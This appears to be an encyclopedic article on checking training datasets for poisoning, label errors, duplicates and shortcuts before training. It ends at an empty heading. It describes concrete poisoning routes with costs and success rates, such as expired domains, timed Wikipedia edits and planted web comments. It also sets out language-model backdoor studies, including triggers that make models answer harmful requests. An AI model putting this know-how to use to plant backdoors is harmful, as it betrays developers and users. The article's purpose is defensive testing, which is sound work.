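# Testing a dataset for poisoning and data errors before training

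## What it means to test a dataset

Testing a dataset means examining its examples for faults before anyone uses them to train or score a machine-learning model. Training adjusts the model until its answers fit the examples, so a fault in the examples can become a fault in the model. Faults can arise by accident when the data is collected, or an attacker can introduce them through data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or changing training examples to change what the trained model does.

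The examples a model learns from make up its training set. Developers score the trained model on a separate evaluation set, which should not overlap with the training set because a model can do well on an example by memorising it. An example usually has an input, such as a photograph, a row in a table or a passage of text, and a label, which is the recorded answer, such as "cat", "repaid the loan" or "hate speech". Many checks compare embeddings instead of the inputs themselves. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input, and two photographs of cats have similar embeddings even if few of their pixels match.

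Testing a dataset before training means testing it before the training run it will be used for. For a language model, that run may be pretraining, the first and largest stage, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises anyone acquiring a dataset to verify "as much as possible" that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in. The qualification is warranted because *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that survives defences applied to the data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the removal of suspicious examples alongside defences that work during training or on the finished model.

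### Detection and sensitivity

Testing a dataset can mean checking whether it already contains planted or faulty examples, which is detection. It can also mean measuring how much the result would change if a few examples were different, which is sensitivity. Findings about one don't reliably predict the other.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) re-examined a trial of small loans in Mexico and found that whether the estimated average effect on household profit is positive or negative depends on one of the 16,500 observations. Nothing marks that observation as wrong, so even a perfect detection check would pass the dataset. They show that such sensitivity doesn't require gross outliers or a badly specified model. It arises when the effect is small relative to the noise in the data.

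Three numbers measure how well a detection check works. Recall is the share of bad examples that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. The false-positive rate is the share of good examples that the check wrongly flags. If a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 bad ones, and a check flags 150 examples of which 80 are bad, its recall is 80%, its precision is 53%, and its false-positive rate is about 0.7% (70 of 9,900). If only 10 of the 10,000 were bad, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the check would flag 8 bad examples and about 71 good ones, so its precision would fall to roughly 10%. Poisoned examples are often rare, so even a check with a low false-positive rate may flag mostly good examples.

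Every method of detecting poisoning, however good its score, rests on an assumption about the data or the attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels alone, so every altered picture still showed a correctly labelled cat. A model trained on them leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. This is a backdoor, behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. They also point to a trigger that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image pushes ImageNet classifiers towards the class "tennis ball", even when the training data is unaltered. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, they argue, nothing separates a planted trigger from a natural feature.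 A method might assume, for instance, that planted examples sit apart from clean ones in the embeddings, but an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

A tester can measure sensitivity without guessing what poison looks like. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) propose measuring sensitivity in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, as the alternative to searching by hand through a dataset too large to read. The tester still has to specify what kind of change to consider, and the result doesn't show whether such a change has already happened.

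### A formal definition of dataset robustness

Let D be a dataset of n examples, A a learning method, and φ a quantity computed from what A learns. It could be an accuracy, an estimated effect, or the model's score for one class on a single input. Choose a threshold τ that φ does not reach on the original data. The dataset robustness is then

r = min { k : φ(A(D′)) ≥ τ for some D′ that differs from D in k examples }

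or, as a share, r/n. Where the worry is that φ might fall, the inequality turns round. For an evaluation set, A is the scoring procedure and φ might be the lead of one model over another.

This is a worst-case number because it concerns the most damaging k changes, and k random errors usually do much less harm. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful patterns of error in tables and found that corrupting around 5% of the data in a structured way hurt models far more than random errors did.

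Authors differ in what they count as a change, so their numbers differ too. Broderick and colleagues remove examples, and *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies their measure to gene-expression data. Gupta and colleagues change only labels. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) allows any mixture of modified, added and removed examples. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) found that relabelling can flip a prediction with fewer examples than removal. This makes sense because a relabelled example stops supporting one answer and starts supporting the other. Some authors also report r − 1, the largest number of changes that cannot alter the result, instead of r.

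Whether r is quoted as a count or a share also matters, because Souly and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model is nearly constant across dataset sizes. The same count may be a reassuring share of a small dataset but a trivial share of a large one.

A dataset has a separate r for each result that somebody wants to rely on. In a collection of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found a "0" that a linear classifier could read as "4" after two label changes among thousands of training examples. Other digits in the same collection may need many more. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises averaging attack success over randomly chosen inputs because the average mixes easy targets with hard ones.

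Finding r exactly is rarely practical. With 400 examples, testing every possible removal of four would require more than a billion repeat analyses, which Broderick and colleagues estimate would take over 33 years at one second each. Practical methods instead approximate r or bound it from above or below.

### The same data under two learners

The role of A in the definition is easy to overlook. Nearest-neighbour classification illustrates it with a method simple enough to work through on paper. The method gives a new input the majority label among the k training examples closest to it.

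Suppose the five training examples closest to a new photograph are all labelled "cat". With k = 1, only the closest one counts, so relabelling it "dog" flips the prediction. With k = 5, relabelling two of them still leaves a three-to-two vote for "cat", and relabelling a third changes the prediction to "dog". The photograph and dataset are the same, but r is 1 for the first learner and 3 for the second.

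Jia and colleagues prove the general rule. If the leading label has s₁ votes and the runner-up s₂, then, leaving aside a term for breaking ties, the prediction survives any

⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

changes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A single vote gives 0 and a unanimous five gives 2, matching the count above. Such a proof, that no change within a stated budget can alter a stated result, is a certificate.

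The certificate assumes a fixed k, and Li, Wang and Wang (2023) object to this in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*. In practice, software tries many values of k on the training set and keeps the one with the fewest errors. A planted example far from the photograph can change the chosen k from three to five, which can flip the prediction even though the photograph's three closest neighbours stay the same. The learner A therefore has to include the tuning and any data cleaning as well as the nearest-neighbour rule.

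More complex models differ in the same way. Yang and colleagues compared text classifiers on the same test examples and found that flipping a prediction typically took more relabelled training examples for classifiers built on BERT, an older language model that supplies embeddings, than for plain logistic regression. When they deliberately corrupted training labels, accuracy hardly changed up to a noise level of 30%, but the number of further changes needed to flip a prediction fell clearly. A model can therefore score well on accuracy even when its training dataset has already lost much of its margin.

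### Kinds of perturbation

Here, a perturbation is any change to a dataset's examples or labels, whether an attacker or a faulty process made it. The three attacks in the table follow the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which calls the indiscriminate kind "availability poisoning". The loan example comes from Gupta and colleagues, the red square from Khaddaj and colleagues, and the cases of missing values and selection bias from Zhu and colleagues.

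| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | An attacker degrades the model on inputs in general | Spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail teaches a filter to block genuine messages |
| Targeted poisoning | An attacker changes the answer for one or a few chosen inputs | A loan applicant tampers with training data so that the model approves that applicant's loan |
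| Backdoor poisoning | An attacker ties an answer to a trigger | A small red square sits on 1% of the training images, all relabelled as one class |
| Label error | The recorded answer is wrong | A handwritten "0" carries the label "4" |
| Non-random missing values | Gaps follow a pattern | Wages are missing more often for patients who pay their own bills |
| Selection bias | Some kinds of example never enter the dataset | A computer fault in a gynaecology ward drops some women from the records |
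| Duplicates | The same example appears repeatedly, perhaps slightly altered | A customer appears twice, once with the street name abbreviated |
| Shortcut | A feature predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task | Nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass |

Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, according to NIST, because it lowers them. Targeted and backdoor poisoning can leave those figures almost unchanged. An attacker also does not always need wrong labels. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the inputs but someone else labels them, so a search for label errors may find nothing.

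Accidental faults also have patterns. Zhu and colleagues tried to predict where the gaps fell in more than 1,100 columns from 398 public census tables, using the other columns. For 91% of the columns, the predictions had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9. That figure may somewhat overstate how predictable the gaps are, because guessing that every value is missing would score as high on a column that is almost all gaps. Even so, deleting incomplete rows from tables like these probably removes some kinds of people more than others.

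Shortcuts fit least comfortably in the list, since every example may be genuine and every label right. The name comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who treat many failures of deep learning as symptoms of this one problem. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives image backgrounds, textures, rare words and clinical rules of thumb as examples, and warns that average accuracy can stay high while results for some groups are unacceptable. *UNMASK* (2026) offers a formal test. An attribute a is suspect for a label y when

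P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

that is, when knowing the attribute (A in this formula, not the learner) changes the odds of the label. Pointed ears pass this test for "cat" just as grass does for "cow". Somebody who understands the task still has to decide which of the two belongs to it, and a model trained on the data may use only some of the cues available.

### Why checks before training still train models

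Many checks done before training still need a trained model, because the definition of r makes robustness depend on what a learner does with the data, and because embeddings have to come from some model. The tester therefore uses a proxy model, a small or existing model that stands in for the intended one.

Testing a dataset can require training many models. To measure how strongly a planted red square affected classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation by looking for damaging error patterns with a fast pipeline, then applying what they find to a slower one. They report a speed-up of more than ten times on datasets with millions of rows.

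A result from a small proxy model may not hold for the full-size model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied the small models that AI companies train to choose between candidate pretraining datasets. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and another on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset produced the better model at one common learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model), but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

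The proposed remedy is to train the proxy at a much lower learning rate. The effect of each step then depends mainly on how much learning from the training data helps the model fit the validation data, because effects that grow with the square of the step size become negligible. Across 23 candidate datasets, lowering the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation between the proxy's results and those of a tuned one-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. These experiments concerned the general quality of datasets, so they do not show that a proxy trained at such a low rate would also detect a handful of planted examples.

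## Tracing the data's origin and choosing what to test for

Before running any model over a dataset, a tester can work out who was in a position to change it, what they could have changed, and how much. This takes little effort and helps the tester decide which later checks are worth the computing time. For example, finding 50 bad examples hidden among 20,000 requires a different check than finding bad data from a supplier who wrote a quarter of the dataset.

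### Who can change the data

Many large image datasets contain only web links, each with a caption or label, because hosting the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from those links, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can serve different images from the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, for $60. The buyer could not have changed the captions, because they are in the published list.

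That was enough to poison a model. On a private copy of the collection, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on the result, which misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials. They also bought some of the expired domains behind ten datasets and logged the requests, counting more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had done so. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

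Wikipedia is harder to poison because editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there after editors remove it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues showed that the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined this with data on how quickly editors undid edits, and estimated that well-timed changes could have entered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Limits on how fast one account can edit would have lowered both figures, and both describe the snapshot procedure in 2022.

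Companies also collect fine-tuning data from the public. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish between contributors who submit finished examples, and so control both question and answer, and those who chat with a company's model and control only the questions. In their experiments, 50 malicious examples among roughly 5,000 benign ones made a fine-tuned model leak other contributors' questions. The share of these questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for one 14-billion-parameter model. The best filter they tried reached an F1 score of only 0.378 on the malicious examples.

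Insiders have the most freedom to poison a dataset. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain and distribute datasets are honest, which is reasonable for the attacks they study but leaves out a dishonest employee. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that standard security practice does not cover insiders, or outsiders who fake a trusted developer's credentials and alter an existing dataset. They add that a team can inherit poison by generating its training data with somebody else's model. Paid contractors who write fine-tuning examples could also introduce poison, though researchers have done less to study how practical this is.

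### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and many of those pages carry text that their owners did not write. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much text planted in comment sections would still be there when training starts. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

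P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured)

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. To estimate how many are, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted ones, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the software that turns a web page into plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally they applied the Dolma 3 filters in order. Rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained after that, or 5.5% overall. The result is

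0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus must try about 190,000.

The 3.4% estimate is probably too high. It counts every page with a comment section, but only about 23% of such pages in the study's tally of commenting platforms accepted posts without an account. An attacker who did not open accounts would reach roughly 0.03% of pages if the later stages stayed the same. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. The method is still useful because a tester can measure each factor separately on the pipeline that produced the dataset, and the total changes in proportion to each factor.

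Tracing the data's origin can also rule out a poisoning route. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because a browser fills the slots only when somebody opens the page. Advertisers therefore have almost no way to get text into a corpus built from such an archive.

What to test for depends on the kind of poison as well as its route into the data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of them and a planted trigger in 6.7%, but fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In a rewritten corpus, slanted claims therefore deserve more attention than strange strings.

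Such claims affect models, though less after further training. Graf and colleagues made them 0.1% of the pretraining text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model preferred the attacker's chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%.

### The 250-document result

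A poison budget is the number or share of examples that the tester assumes an attacker can add or change. To set one, the tester needs some idea of how many poisoned examples it takes to do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

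The poisoning was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test it, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

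Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, they continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the second, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

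The study does not show that 250 documents can plant every behaviour in every model. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part, notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and in one experiment, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a pretraining backdoor can survive later training on clean data, but the backdoor was much weaker with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned.

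Documents also vary in length, so a budget should give the amount of text as well as the number of documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer. An attacker limited to short comments, however, would probably need many more pages than the estimated 190,000. The comments in the HalfLife study averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them hold fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of the poison that Souly and colleagues used.

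### Why the budget needs both a count and a share

Suppose a team is about to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens and assumes, as earlier work on pretraining poisoning did, that an attacker can poison 0.1% of them. That is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but their attack needed only 250. A screening method that does well against 155,000 poisoned documents may miss all 250. The gap grows with the corpus, because ten times as much text means ten times as many poisoned documents at 0.1%, while the number an attacker needs barely changes.

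But some kinds of poisoning do depend on the poison's share of the dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, the poison consists of answers from a language model told to favour something, such as Catholicism, with every open mention of it removed afterwards. Fine-tuning on 2,000 of these answers and 3,000 clean ones shifted a model about as much as fine-tuning on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, because the poisoned share was 40% both times.

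General damage to a model also appears to follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results fit

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the experiments. If a were 1.5, for example, cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage by a factor of about 32. Both constants drifted with the size of the model and the length of training, so a value taken from somebody else's small model is a weak guide. They also prove that a smooth training problem would normally give a = 2, and the values they observed were not whole numbers. A tester who assumed that small amounts of corruption were harmless because the damage shrinks with the square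 of the share could therefore be too optimistic.

For a new kind of attack, it is often unclear whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. Hu and colleagues varied the amount of poison in a corpus of fixed size, and Graf and colleagues did the same for each model size. The number and share therefore changed together, so neither study's results can separate the two. A tester can separate them on a small model by keeping the poisoned examples fixed and doubling the clean ones. The number matters if the effect stays the same, and the share matters if the effect falls by as much as it would after halving the poison in the original dataset. Until someone has run that experiment, it is safer to state both the number and the share in the specification.

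### Hashes, snapshots and provenance records

Cryptographic hashes can block some poisoning routes without anyone having to look for poison. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If the maintainer of an image list publishes a hash for each image at the time of collection, downloaders can hash the files they receive and discard any that don't match. This stops the expired-domain attack, provided the maintainer computed the hashes before the attacker took over the domain.

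A matching hash proves that the file is the one the maintainer saw, but not that it was clean, because a poisoned image also has a valid hash. A mismatch does not prove malice either, since websites often resize and re-encode images. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online in 2023, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded about 62% of the surviving images, most of which had presumably changed for harmless reasons. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft an image to match one.

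Hashes also have to cover the downloaded data itself, and somebody has to check them. The publishers of LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, released hashes of the links and captions, which offer no protection if the image behind a link changes. Two older face datasets did have image hashes, but nearly all the available download programs didn't check them. The maintainers of six datasets added image hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

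A digital signature ties a dataset to its publisher. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it. A valid signature proves that the key holder approved this exact version. It does not protect against an insider who is authorized to sign or a thief who has the key.

A versioned snapshot is a dated, frozen copy of the dataset. Teams can use it to confirm that they worked from the same data, and testers can use it to list what changed between versions. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of the same web page and treating newly added comments as higher risk. Freezing a dataset also preserves any poison in it, so Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot back and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of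 vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from randomly timed edits. Both figures depend on editors recognising bad edits, and they may miss one that looks like ordinary prose or is in an article few people read.

Provenance records show where each example came from, when, who supplied it and how it was processed. With good records, a team that discovers a malicious contributor can remove everything that person supplied, and a tester can measure how much of the dataset each outsider controlled. The records can be false, and even accurate ones can mislead, since a page from a reputable newspaper may include comments from anyone. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend handling comments separately from a page's main text, which requires recording the origin of each passage and not just the page's address.

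### A filled-in test specification

The results of this work fit into a short specification. The example below is for an imaginary company that wants to fine-tune a customer-service assistant on 20,000 questions and answers. Staff wrote 12,000 of them, an outside supplier generated 5,000 with its own language model, and customers submitted 3,000 through a web form that accepts at most 50 per account. The specification has two columns, one for each of the company's worries.

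| Entry | Planted trigger | Slanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3,000 customer submissions | 5,000 answers from the supplier |
| Who could change it | Anyone with an account | The supplier, or whoever trained the supplier's model |
| Suspected change | Added examples that teach the assistant to answer harmful requests when a certain phrase is present | Answers that subtly favour the supplier's products |
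| Budget | 300 examples (six accounts), or 1.5% of the dataset | 5,000 examples, or 25% of the dataset |
| Learning method | The company's usual fine-tuning run, including its filters | The same |
| Quantity to protect | Share of 500 harmful test requests that the assistant answers, with and without added phrases | Share of 200 neutral questions on which the assistant recommends the supplier |
| Counts as failure | Any phrase raises the share by 5 percentage points | The share is 5 points higher than for a model trained on staff examples alone |
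| Integrity evidence | Account and time of each submission | Signed file from the supplier, with a hash |

The budgets are based on what each party could do, rather than on what a detection method handles well. Six accounts is a guess, and the company should revise it if opening an account takes only an email address. The supplier's signature is worth having, but it would not protect against the suspected change in the right-hand column, because the supplier would be signing its own slanted answers.

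Each column sets a specific target for the later checks. A screening method for the customer submissions has to find as few as 300 planted examples among 20,000. The dataset passes the sensitivity check for the left-hand column if its robustness r is greater than 300, where r is the smallest number of changed examples that would cause the stated failure. This is hard to show for a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger and can try only a limited list of phrases.

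The specification also treats the 12,000 staff examples as trustworthy, and the right-hand column uses them as its baseline. If the company has reason to worry about an insider, the specification needs a third column and a different baseline.

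## Finding wrong labels, duplicates and misleading cues

Once testers have the specification, they can start checking the examples. Ordinary errors are a sensible place to begin because they occur even in well-known datasets and much of the software for finding them is free. This section covers wrong labels, examples that appear in both the training and evaluation sets, and misleading cues, or shortcuts.

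### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the predictions of a model trained on other examples from the same dataset. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced the method in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. The method needs only the labels and a classifier that gives a probability for each class, so it works on images, text and tables.

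The tester first splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them, and records its predicted probabilities for the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every example an out-of-sample probability, meaning one from a model that never trained on that example. Skipping this step can hide almost every error, because a model that trains on a wrong label for long enough will repeat it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a classifier on small images, 39.4% of which had wrong labels. After two passes through the data, its predictions differed from the labels on 39.5% of the training images, but after 40 passes they differed on only 0.6%.

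The second step sets a threshold for each class j, equal to the average probability that the model gives class j among the examples labelled j:

tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ p(j | x)

where the sum runs over the nⱼ examples x with that label. Models are often more confident about some classes than others, and separate thresholds allow for this.

Next, the method counts an example as likely to belong to class j if p(j | x) is at least tⱼ. If an example passes several thresholds, it goes to the most probable of those classes, and if it passes none, the method leaves it out. The counts form a table of given labels against likely labels, and any example whose two labels differ is a suspect. Finally, the method ranks the suspects from lowest to highest by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class.

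Here is an invented example with ten photographs.

| Photo | Given label | P(cat) | P(dog) | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.97 | 0.03 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 4 | cat | 0.93 | 0.07 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.91 | 0.09 | cat |
| 6 | cat | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 8 | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| 9 | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
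| 10 | dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |

The threshold for "cat" is the average of P(cat) over photos 1 to 6, which is 0.80. The threshold for "dog" is the average of P(dog) over photos 7 to 10, which is 0.55. The count table is then:

| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 5 | 1 |
| Labelled dog | 1 | 2 |

Confident learning flags photos 6 and 10. Photo 6 scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 and photo 10 scores −0.80, so a person should check photo 6 first. A simpler rule, flagging every mismatch between label and prediction, would also flag photo 9. Confident learning leaves it out because this model usually gives cats high probabilities, so 0.60 is weak evidence that the photo shows a cat.

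The table also gives an estimate of the error rate. Its second row covers only three of the four photos labelled "dog", so the method scales that row up to four, and its one suspected error becomes 1.33. Adding the error from the first row gives 2.33 errors in ten photos, or 23%.

### How well label checks work

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after deliberately switching 20% or 40% of the labels. It found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On ImageNet, where they did not know in advance which labels were wrong, they looked at 500 images flagged by a variant of the method and judged that 58% had a real problem. Some of these images fit several classes or belonged to classes that overlap. The count table is good at exposing overlapping classes. It showed 645 images labelled "projectile" that were probably missiles, and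 two separate classes both called "maillot", a type of swimsuit. Relabelling individual images would not fix overlapping or duplicate classes.

The theory behind confident learning assumes that every picture of a cat is equally likely to be mislabelled "dog". In practice, annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred or half-hidden cat, so results on artificial errors may be too optimistic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates more realistic test data by damaging the inputs and letting a pool of classifiers vote on the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that methods for finding wrong or missing boxes around objects did much worse on real errors than earlier studies had found on artificial ones. The best F1 score was 59.3% on one collection of images and 43.5% on another.

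Confident learning also requires several extra training runs, but some alternatives need less training. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared detectors on images and tables in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* and found that none was best everywhere. The most reliable one needs a single training run. For each example, it averages the model's class probabilities over all passes through the data, then measures how far the highest average among the other classes exceeds the average for the given label. This can work even though the model trains on the wrong labels, because models tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise the exceptions.

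Li and colleagues propose a check for wrong labels that can be used after a model has memorised them. For each example, it computes the gradient, which describes how training would adjust the model's parameters to fit the label better. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but leaves much of its pattern intact, so the check compares only the pattern with the average for each class. It then swaps in the label of the closest other class and flags the example if that label fits better.

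This method took 14 seconds on 5,000 images, while confident learning took about 23 minutes. About 94% of the examples it flagged had wrong labels, compared with 85% for confident learning, but it flagged fewer examples overall. It was weakest on classes that are easy to confuse. In a 100-class dataset, it found 54% of the labelling mistakes people had made between unrelated classes, but only 28% of those between related classes.

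### Near-duplicates across splits

A random split can leave many evaluation examples with a near-duplicate in the training set. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) describes a collection of retail photographs in which a random split left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training set. A model correctly classified 43.8% of the test images that had a copy, compared with 28.7% of those that didn't. Memorisation might not explain the whole gap, since photographs that shops reuse could also be easier to recognise.

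To find such pairs, a tester can search the training set for the closest match to each evaluation example. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) does this by comparing embeddings with cosine similarity, a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as matches. *FineVision* (2025) used a threshold of 0.95 to compare a large training collection with the images in 66 public test sets. The publishers kept the flagged images in the release because a high score does not prove that one image is a copy of the other.

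The right similarity measure and threshold for finding duplicates depend on the data. Medical scans of the same body part all look similar, and *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that a common perceptual-hash setting flagged 93% of the test images in a control set of chest X-rays. Correlating the pixels directly worked better. In a collection of brain scans, raising the correlation threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the number of flagged test images only from 460 to 432. This small drop suggests that the flagged images are real copies and that the result doesn't depend mostly on the choice of threshold.

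Once the tester has found the matches, the remedy is to put each group of near-duplicates entirely into one split. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, measures the remaining problem with a leakage rate:

L = (test examples with a group member in training) / (all test examples)

The rate was 0.75 for a random split and 0 for a split by group. The zero follows from splitting by group, so it is only as reliable as the grouping. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) groups images that are connected by a chain of matches. If A matches B and B matches C, all three share a group, even if A and C look quite different. *E-Waste-Bench* instead requires each image's perceptual hash to differ from that of the group's central image by at most 6 of 64 bits. This keeps the images in each group similar, but it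 can put two similar images in different groups and therefore on opposite sides of the split.

### Shortcut tests

A tester can check for shortcuts by training a classifier on information that should reveal nothing about the answer, such as file names, image sizes, or questions without the pictures they refer to. If the classifier does clearly better on held-out examples than always guessing the most common class, the dataset contains a shortcut. A classifier can combine hundreds of weak clues, while the formula from *UNMASK* checks whether one attribute changes the odds of a label.

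Many evaluation sets have no training set. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore splits the test set itself into parts, typically five. A model trains on only the text of four parts, then answers the questions in the fifth without seeing any images. Each part is held out once, and the average score estimates how much of the test a model could solve without the images. Each question also gets its own score, which helps the designer choose questions to remove.

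A high score from the blind model shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. The blind model was trained on the test set's answers, which are not in an ordinary model's training data. To find out whether a trained model relies on a cue, the tester can remove the cue from the test examples and score the model again.

### The RVL-CDIP audit

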